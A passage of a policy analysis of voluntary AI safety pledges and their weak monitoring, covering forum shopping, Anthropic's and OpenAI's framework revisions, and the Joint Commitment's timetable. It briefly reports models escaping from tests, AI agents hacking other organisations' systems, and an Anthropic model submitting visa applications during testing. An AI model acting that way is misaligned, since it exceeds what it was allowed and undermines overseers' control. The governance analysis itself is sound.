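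Even a report required by law may lead to little follow-up. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

### Did the pledges delay law?

Critics argue that voluntary pledges let governments delay legislation by appearing to act. The US federal record fits this account. More than three years after the White House commitments, the main binding rules on frontier safety come from states. When Mythos raised alarm in Washington in 2026, the administration considered a compulsory review of new models before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Another White House pledge followed in September.

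Canada's experience looks similar. Its code was meant to apply until a bill became law, but the bill died in January 2025 and the code stayed in place. There is no good evidence, though, that the pledges kept either country from passing a law. The Canadian bill died because Parliament's session ended during a change of prime minister. The Trump administration opposes much AI regulation, arguing that it slows innovation, and has also tried to stop state laws, so it would probably have resisted a federal statute even without the pledges.

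An Illinois bill provides more direct evidence of a pledge taking the place of law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected a developer from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met certain safety requirements. A developer with a similar safety protocol could have met those requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules of the EU code. Signing the code could therefore have helped protect a company from lawsuits in Illinois. The state enacted a separate law, which accepts only equivalent federal rules as a substitute for its own.

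California provides the best evidence on the other side. Its legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, about three months after the Seoul summit, so the pledges had not persuaded legislators that a law was unnecessary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the objection CSIS quotes is that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later, the legislature used the voluntary frameworks as an argument for SB 53. The bill's findings state that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so the state needed to make it mandatory.

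The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU code, welcomed the Seoul pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

A more persuasive criticism is that the pledges limited what the law would demand. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practices became law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also observed a move away from liability and towards transparency after the veto. SB 53 omits the power to shut a model down completely, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Late in the process, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential.

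*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies would have lobbied even without the pledges, so it is uncertain how much the pledges contributed to the weakening. Legislators probably found it easier to agree on duties that companies had already accepted, and harder to go beyond them.

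If the pledges did set a ceiling, California's government now wants to raise it. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards. The recommendations include independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown or limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are still only recommendations. The announcement also cites recent incidents in which models escaped from tests, and these may have done more than the pledges to prompt the recommendations.

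### What carried over into statute

One specific promise seems to have mattered more than the number of pledges. The Seoul text repeated all eight White House promises. If repetition carried promises into law, each should have had a similar chance. California's SB 53 has clear counterparts to about three of them: testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights, and publishing information about new models. It does not require companies to share safety information with one another, reward outsiders who find flaws, study AI's effects on society, or work on the world's greatest challenges. A separate California law covers labels for AI-made content.

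Some of the missing promises have little to do with catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that SB 53 omits them. But the eight promises did not include a safety framework, the central duty in all three state laws. That became a common commitment only in Seoul.

The idea of legally requiring a written safety protocol predates the Seoul summit, however. SB 1047 already included this requirement when it was introduced in February 2024, three months earlier. Other parts of SB 53 have different origins. The threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Seoul text does not mention whistleblower protection, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended it.

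The Seoul pledge probably contributed evidence that developers could meet the duty. Only three of its original signatories had a framework before the summit, but ten had one soon after the deadline. That made it much easier for California's legislators to describe frameworks as an established practice among major developers. A single pledge with the same contents and date could have had this effect.

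The best argument for the overlap is that several rounds of drafting may have given the people who wrote the rules more chances to improve the wording. CSIS thinks the texts resemble one another because many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on them at about the same time. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped to lead work on the code and was an author of the California report. But they would have gained some of this drafting experience from the laws alone, and it did not depend on companies repeatedly making the same promise.

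Other pledges could still gain influence through SB 53 in one way. The law names none of them, but it requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A critic could argue that a promise found in several pledges represents such a consensus, but it is hard to decide which texts count. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 meeting where participants warned that treating too many AI governance texts as foundations for the rest could weaken the ability of any one text to organise the field, though they did not regard the growing number of texts as a problem in itself.

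## Did companies choose the easier pledges or keep only the convenient parts?

A company can avoid an inconvenient promise in several ways. It can refuse the pledge that contains the promise and accept an easier one, which is forum shopping. It can sign the pledge and then not keep that promise, which is selective compliance. Since the Seoul summit, it can also change what it promised, because the main Seoul commitment is to follow a safety framework that the company writes itself. Each of these leaves different evidence, and extra pledges do not make all of them easier, though critics often treat them as the same thing.

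Evidence of forum shopping would be a company turning down a strict pledge and accepting a looser one on the same subject, or at least pointing to the looser one as a substitute. A refusal alone proves little, since a company can also refuse a pledge that has no rivals. Selective compliance would show after signing, if companies did the easy parts and skipped the hard ones. Blaming the overlap for that would also require evidence that companies used the differences between texts, for example by answering a complaint under one pledge with the narrower wording of another. Rewriting is the easiest to detect, because old versions of the frameworks are public, but the company's reason for changing the wording still needs explaining.

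### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The EU code is the best place to look for evidence that companies chose easier pledges, because it was the most detailed of the six and developers had only a few weeks to decide. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 and asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, although the Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company may sign at any time.

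Meta refused to sign the EU's code on 18 July. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not say which measures he meant. He also shared European businesses' fear that the code would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt companies building on them.

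He also did not name another pledge as a substitute. He could have argued that the White House and Seoul commitments Meta had accepted, and the safety framework it had published that February, made the code unnecessary, but he objected to the code's relationship with the law instead. Refusing did not release Meta from the AI Act, and Kroet reported that companies outside the code would face more inspections. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, likewise expected signatories to receive less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta gave up those advantages to keep the freedom to decide how it would comply, not to swap one pledge for another.

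xAI took a middle course. On 31 July it said that it would sign the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its statement described other parts of the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. The company did not answer when Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether it would sign the other two chapters. It never did, and its statement mentioned no alternative pledge either.

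Which chapters are easiest depends on the company. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and involves the most elaborate testing, while the transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider. A company looking for the least work would probably not have chosen the safety chapter. But xAI had already drafted a safety framework, so it had begun some of that chapter's work, and a copyright policy might have limited the data it could train on.

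xAI was certainly selective, but it was open about it. The Commission let companies sign chapters separately, and the European Commission states beside its list of signatories that xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means". Nobody reading the list could mistake xAI for a full signatory. Its choice also did not depend on there being several pledges, because one pledge in three chapters was enough.

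### A pledge that Meta helped to start

Meta's case in 2026 is more suspicious. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says that by June Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its most capable models. On 29 September, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a new White House pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had, and cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

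Cihon and colleagues count creating new venues as a form of forum shopping. They add that governments sometimes move an issue to a powerless body to placate people at home, and companies could do the same. The new pledge partly fits that description. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before.

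In other respects, the pledge is hard to call the easy option. Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, neither of which was in the 2023 White House commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already accepted the EU code in full when they signed, so they were not using the pledge to avoid the code. Signing the pledge, which has no legal force in the US, could not release Meta from its European duties. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pledge with EU fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

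The timing also suggests a different motive. The pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations' systems, and some developers were calling for a slower pace. Companies may have wanted to reassure the public or to discourage an American law, in which case the pledge would have been competing with legislation. The case for forum shopping would be much stronger with evidence that Meta had cited the new pledge against a stricter one.

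Even if Meta did prefer a looser venue, the result need not be worse. Cihon and colleagues discuss the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate, which some observers credit with obtaining non-binding commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. If Meta was never going to sign the EU code, its promise to work with an auditor is a gain, and it would be a loss only if Meta would otherwise have accepted something stricter.

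### How the wording left room to choose

Near-identical promises can apply to very different models. The White House's July 2023 text, which Wang and colleagues quote, covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", while its September text compared a new model with the company's own best.

The change probably made the pledge stricter for the companies that joined in September. Adobe, IBM and Salesforce were unlikely to build a model stronger than GPT-4 soon, so any July promises that covered only such models would have required little of them. Under the September wording, each had to apply the promises to its own next flagship. Palantir was still an unusual case, because a company that mainly uses other developers' models may have no flagship to compare.

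The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. If it means the models of July 2023, the text came to cover most serious models within two years, because fairly ordinary ones had overtaken GPT-4 by then. If it means the models available when a new one is released, the text covers only a model that beats every other on its release day, so a developer that always comes second never has to keep those promises. The table below uses the second reading for both White House texts and adds the Seoul definition.

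| A company's new model | July 2023 text | September 2023 text | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than every existing model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Equal to the best rival and stronger than the company's last flagship | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stronger than the company's last flagship but behind the leaders | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Weaker and cheaper than the company's own flagship | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

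Amazon signed the July 2023 pledge and another at Seoul. The July text alone would have allowed it to release a model equal to the best on the market without the promised testing. The Seoul text does not allow this, because its definition includes such a model and it repeats the testing promise. Neither text covers a model that trails the leaders. Signing the second pledge created no new gaps, because a narrow pledge does not cancel a broader one that the same company has signed. But a company that has signed both can quote the narrower one and hope its critics do not know the other.

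No company appears to have publicly defended itself in this way. But plenty of evidence shows that companies complied only partially, since signatories did much better at labelling AI-made content than at showing how they protected model weights. If overlap encouraged companies to neglect demanding promises, those with the most pledges should have neglected the promise on model weights most.

Companies that made more pledges were more likely to get credit for protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues list eleven companies that got none. These include all seven that had accepted only the White House commitments by the end of 2024, but only Meta and Inflection among the seven that had also responded to the British request before Bletchley and signed at Seoul. The other five were among the richest developers and had some of the most valuable weights to steal, so their extra pledges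 may have had nothing to do with the difference. But even companies that had made only one pledge kept only part of it.

Companies may have neglected some promises because the promises didn't fit their business, rather than for convenience. Wang and colleagues argue that the White House asked companies with different businesses to make the same promises, including companies that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard. They recommend writing commitments for particular companies or for particular stages in the production of AI. The later Seoul pledge could have done this, but it repeated the list of promises.

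### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

A company that has promised to follow its own framework can make the promise easier to keep by editing the framework. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

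Anthropic's rules on the theft of model weights illustrate the difference. Its 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The 2026 policy sets a similar threshold, a model that could achieve two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one. At that point Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, full logs of its own AI development, and reports on the risks with outside review. It now recommends that the industry protect against very well-resourced attackers, which is roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND.

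*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. The new policy also requires the company to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them.

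Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

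Competitors' actions can now loosen or tighten Anthropic's obligations. The company has promised to follow some of the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI notes that it will also match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about as much. Anthropic has since revised the policy further, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

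The size of this change depends on how one read the old policy. A commenter in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented it as unconditional and could have stated any condition directly. A footnote added in October 2024 did allow the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the policy's executive summary did not mention this, and in 2026 Anthropic made what had been a remote exception the basis of the whole policy.

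OpenAI had added a similar clause ten months earlier. Its first framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version still required safeguards before OpenAI released a highly capable model, but let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

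These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's revision, but both companies made some of their safeguards depend on other companies' conduct, which outsiders cannot easily observe. A critic trying to show that OpenAI has broken its framework may first have to establish what a rival did and whether that rival's safeguards were comparable.

A company can loosen its written commitments and still act cautiously. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, according to Rugaber and colleagues, even though its framework had contained the clause about rivals for more than a year. Such restraint may protect the public as well as a promise would, but it gives outsiders less to rely on because a company that was never obliged to hold back can decide differently next time.

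### How the revisions affected several pledges at once

Anthropic says its 2025 policy helps satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar approach to the EU code in July 2026, when it explained how its safety work fitted the text. Using one set of practices for several pledges is efficient, but the pledges then provide less protection than one would expect from their number, because a company that weakens a document serving two pledges does less under both.

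Anthropic explained its revision at length, as called for in the Seoul text. But a policy of weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and of considering what rivals are doing, is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. A company could reply that it has redrawn its thresholds, which the Seoul text allows. This weakness exists because each company writes its own standard, so it would have existed even if Seoul had been the only pledge.

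The Seoul promise should also have eased the problem that Anthropic described, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made it too. Anthropic would have had much less reason to fear pausing alone if it had expected them to keep the promise, but evidently it was not confident that they would.

A way to verify what rivals did might have helped, but more signatures probably would not have. Anthropic writes that the best solution is likely to be outside bodies with authority over every leading developer, and that countries should align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. This gives some support to the view that one strong international pledge would have been better than six weaker ones, though Anthropic's call for alignment was about national regulation.

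### What the lists of signatories made visible

The leading American developers accepted nearly all the pledges, whereas forum shopping would scatter companies across different ones. Of the first seven White House signatories, this count excludes Inflection, which had lost most of its staff by the time of the Seoul summit. The other six each had three more pledges to accept or refuse: the Bletchley policies, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. They accepted in seventeen of eighteen cases, and the exception was Meta, which refused the EU code.

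Canada's code is an exception to this pattern because none of the six companies accepted it. They may have wanted to avoid its third-party audit measure or seen little value in a national code from a smaller market. Widespread signing does not prove good faith either, because a company that intends to keep only the convenient parts also has good reason to sign.

The lists did make refusals easy to see. When the Commission published its first list of signatories, Bertuzzi reported Meta's refusal alongside the names of the companies that had signed. Stanciuc could call Meta the last holdout from federal reviews because OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early access in May. A single refusal can look like a disagreement about a particular text, but two within a year make it fair to question a company's attitude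 to outside scrutiny. Repeated, similar requests to the same few companies therefore gave outsiders information that one request could not.

A list of signatories is much less useful once a company has signed. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments before they made their safeguards depend on rivals' actions, and they stayed on the list afterwards. Readers could notice the change only by comparing successive versions of long policy documents. The list of White House signatories also didn't show that most of them had published nothing adequate about protecting their model weights. Refusing a pledge was therefore more visible than neglecting or revising one, which gives companies a reason to sign everything.

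There is much better evidence that companies complied selectively and rewrote their commitments than that they chose the easier pledges. Overlap between pledges probably caused little of the selective compliance or rewriting. Companies with a single pledge left demanding parts undone at least as often as companies with several, and Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their frameworks because of competitors, without appealing to a looser pledge. Overlap may have made neglect harder to spot by giving critics more texts to compare and letting one document count toward several promises. More seriously, it did not stop companies from retreating from their commitments, because three or more pledges gave them no more assurance about their rivals than one unverified pledge would have.

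## Who was responsible for checking the pledges?

Companies had little reason to trust their rivals' promises, partly because almost nobody had the job of checking them. Of the six pledges made between 2023 and 2025, only the EU code gave a public body the power to demand answers. The table covers these six and two from 2026, and shows whether each pledge had a monitor, required reports, set a date for reviewing progress, or attached a consequence to failure.

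| Pledge | Monitor | Reports | Review date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Public reports on significant new models | None; the promises last until regulation replaces them | None |
| Canada's code, 2023 | None | Public information about systems, but no progress reports | None | None |
| Company policies for Bletchley, 2023 | None | The policies themselves | None | None |
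| Hiroshima code, 2023 | None; the OECD has collected reports since 2025 | Voluntary answers to common questions | None fixed | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | A public safety framework | Frameworks due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| EU code, 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports go to the AI Office | The AI Office can prompt revisions | Fines under the AI Act |
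| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | A White House working group, with unclear powers | Progress reports to a committee of the company's own board | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None | None | None | None |

### What the early pledges left out

In 2023 AI companies promised the White House outside testing of their models, but not outside checks on whether they kept the pledge. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, mentions security tests that independent experts would help carry out. An expert who tests a model looks for dangerous abilities, and has no reason to check whether the company is also guarding its model weights or sharing information with governments. Wang and colleagues found that the administration gave nobody the job of checking the whole pledge.

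When the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023, they promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, but a reporting scheme did not open until fifteen months later.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to share safety details with their home governments, but this gave those governments no duties, such as asking for the details or comparing them with what other governments received. The sixteen original signatories came from six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies also promised to explain what role outsiders played, but a company with no outside checks could keep that promise by saying that outsiders played no role.

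The EU code has a regulator, the AI Office, but the office's powers come from the AI Act and not from any of the pledges.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible when a decision goes wrong. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely. He argued that blaming the person at the top may punish someone who had little to do with the decision, while blaming the whole group lets individuals avoid responsibility.

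With AI pledges, responsibility is unclear mainly among the governments and organisations that might have done the checking. A company might promise the same safety test in Washington and Seoul, describe it in a report to the OECD, and never run it. The company would clearly be responsible for skipping the test. But American officials may have assumed that British testers were examining the model, the British that the OECD was reading the company's report, and the OECD's staff that governments would follow up on whatever the OECD published. Each assumption would be reasonable, but nobody would have checked whether the company ran the test.

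Under Thompson's approach, some of them would be more to blame than others. An official who had obtained the promise and could call the company's chief executive would bear more blame than an analyst who could only publish what the company sent.

Mark Bovens described a problem of many eyes, in which an organisation must answer to several bodies that each want something different. Companies can face this problem while those bodies face the problem of many hands, so a company may answer several sets of questions without anyone following up on the answers.

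### What happened to the possible account-holders

Several of the people and bodies best placed to follow up on the pledges soon left or changed roles. The Biden administration, which had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, left office in January 2025, eighteen months after the first signing. On his first day, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Although the order was separate from the pledge, it had given officials a way to find out what some signatories were doing.

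The British and American testing institutes continued with narrower roles. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which became industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Both bodies still examine models, and may do so better with a clearer focus. But companies had also made promises about bias and other harms to society, and neither institute had ever been responsible for checking a whole pledge.

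The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 was also narrow. Companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the order gave the agencies no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A company could cooperate fully with this review and still neglect its promises on other subjects.

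The AI summits had no permanent secretariat, and the host kept changing. Britain held the first, Britain and South Korea held the second together, and France and then India held the next two. The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were therefore due at a summit run by France, which had not brokered the pledge and wanted to talk more about investment and the public benefits of AI. Britain had brokered it but, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration. METR, rather than any government, compiled the most useful list of companies with frameworks.

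### The OECD's attempt to fill the gap

The OECD opened its reporting scheme for the G7 code a few days before the Paris summit. Organisations answer common questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-made content. Their answers are public and directly comparable, according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed before the launch to report by 15 April.

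Standard questions matter because without them companies can decide for themselves what a promise was about. Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, told the Paris audience that her company's response to the Seoul pledge centred on privacy, security, data and the effects of AI in different languages, while others had concentrated on what she called "sci fi, long-term risks". She wished good luck to the policymakers who had to reconcile the answers, and saw standard questions as the interesting part of the OECD scheme.

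Lisa Soder, of the policy organisation Interface, thought the Seoul frameworks were too vague. Companies wrote that they "may decide" to share information with governments about risks to public safety, which committed them to very little. She wanted governments to get better at overseeing AI and consider putting the commitments into law.

Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, thought voluntary pledges might help bridge the gap between practice and legislation, but complained that they gave developers yet another thing to spend time on. In February 2025, a large developer could be finishing a Seoul framework, preparing answers for the OECD and commenting on drafts of the EU code.

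Sarlin's is the only one of the three complaints that is mainly about the number of pledges. Companies could have interpreted the Seoul text differently and answered it vaguely even if it had been the only pledge. The OECD's questions partly remedied this, although they also gave companies another request to answer.

The first nineteen organisations to report included several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT, but not Meta or xAI, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. The OECD counted fifty or more promises of reports in May 2026, but Cohere's five-month delay shows that a promised report may not yet have been published.

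Meta and xAI faced few consequences for staying out of the OECD's reporting scheme. The G7 code has no list of signatories, so neither company had broken a specific promise to report, and the OECD could not require them to. Nor does any official body check the answers of companies that do report. The scheme therefore improves only two of the four parts of accountability. Its fixed questions make the standard clearer, and the public answers provide information, but companies do not have to answer follow-up questions and face no penalty for poor answers.

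### The White House's new pledge

The one-page Joint Commitment of September 2026 has four points: internal controls on what models can do, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the company's board. Of its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined the first round of White House pledges in 2023, Nvidia had joined the second, and xAI had joined neither. Amazon and Microsoft, both in the first round, did not sign the new pledge.

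In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Connor Martin compares the Joint Commitment with agreements the US government makes with companies when a foreign investment raises security concerns. Martin used to help negotiate these agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He argues that the Joint Commitment leaves it to others to create those conditions.

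Martin's main evidence is the wording. The companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers of controls, and nobody can show that a company has broken a pledge worded as a belief. They use the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings to establish standards and best practices. Martin also found the pledge less detailed than the 2023 commitments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regarded the pledge as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step".

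At the signing, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that five days later he chose the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence to head a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC chairman's role might eventually give the pledge some legal weight, although the task force has announced no plan to use the commission's powers for that purpose.

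The task force soon took its first "action" because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate correction and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would run the task force's working group on the Joint Commitment, while another member would build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as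 one of its subjects. The task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting.

On 3 December the White House published a timetable for the six companies, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
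- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the pledge much easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether the companies have hired auditors, whereas in September the companies only believed they should have them. The rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit suggests that companies respond to a specific task with a public deadline.

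Other parts of the timetable are looser. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the tasks is to publish an audit. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so one with modest standards could pass its audit easily. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The task force may also not be around long enough to follow up, since its 120-day term ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the second deadline.

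Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, listed what outside evaluation needs. Her list, reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), included measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a "clear allocation of responsibilities". The Joint Commitment partly meets the last of these, because each company must have a team, an auditor and a board committee, and two named officials lead the government's working group. It does not require companies to fix the faults an auditor finds.

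Even a single pledge with several layers of checking could create a problem of many hands, spreading responsibility thinly within one company. The safety team may expect the auditor to catch its mistakes, the auditor may rely on the team's records, and the board may read only the auditor's conclusions. Clear instructions about who checks what could prevent this.

Industry leaders have suggested other monitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release. A rival would have the skill and the motive to find faults, but it might also go easy on a company that would soon be testing the rival's models in return. OpenAI has backed a bill in the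 House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

None of the tasks in the December timetable requires a company to report on the promises it made in 2023 or in Seoul, even though those promises also covered outside testing. Duball and the Council on Foreign Relations do not mention any reference to earlier pledges in their accounts of the text. The comparison with 2023 comes from Martin.

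### The Dumfries House Principles

The next set of promises appeared a day after the White House timetable. In September 2026, King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises international discussions, then led confidential talks on ten principles. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff took part.

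The principles are broad. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one is that "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and another is that power "should not be unaccountable". The text adds some practical implications, such as a chance to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions about health or justice. Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies act on any of this.

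It is unclear who accepted the principles. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, while KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites a report that no company formally signed and that royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation refers to participants. A critic who quoted the principles to Microsoft, for example, might first have to show that Microsoft had agreed to them. The text is also a borderline pledge because a charity brokered it, rather than a government or international body.

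The organisers might reasonably reply that they never meant the principles to be enforceable by outsiders. Ditchley said in its announcement that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values. But most of the companies involved had made several earlier promises, and the principles could have been a good occasion to ask what had become of them. The announcement mentions the Bletchley summit only as an event that Ditchley helped to prepare for, and does not describe what companies had promised there or since.

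Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The G20's presidency also rotates among countries, so an agreement without a permanent monitor would have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

### Was the overlap to blame?

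Overlap cannot explain why the first pledge had no monitor. When the White House obtained its commitments in July 2023, none of the other pledges existed, so the administration could not have been relying on another pledge's organizer to check compliance.

Monitoring arrangements mostly became stronger with later pledges, whereas they should have become weaker if brokers had relied on one another more as pledges accumulated. Seoul introduced a deadline, the OECD began to collect reports, the EU code came with a regulator, and the Joint Commitment acquired a timetable and a working group. The Dumfries principles are an exception, though they had a different purpose. No broker appears to have declined to check a pledge because another was already doing so.

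A simpler explanation is that governments wanted agreement quickly, and companies sign a pledge more readily if nobody will check whether they keep it. That would apply whether there was one pledge or six. The problem of many hands also assumes that people share a task, but most of the brokers never took on the checking.

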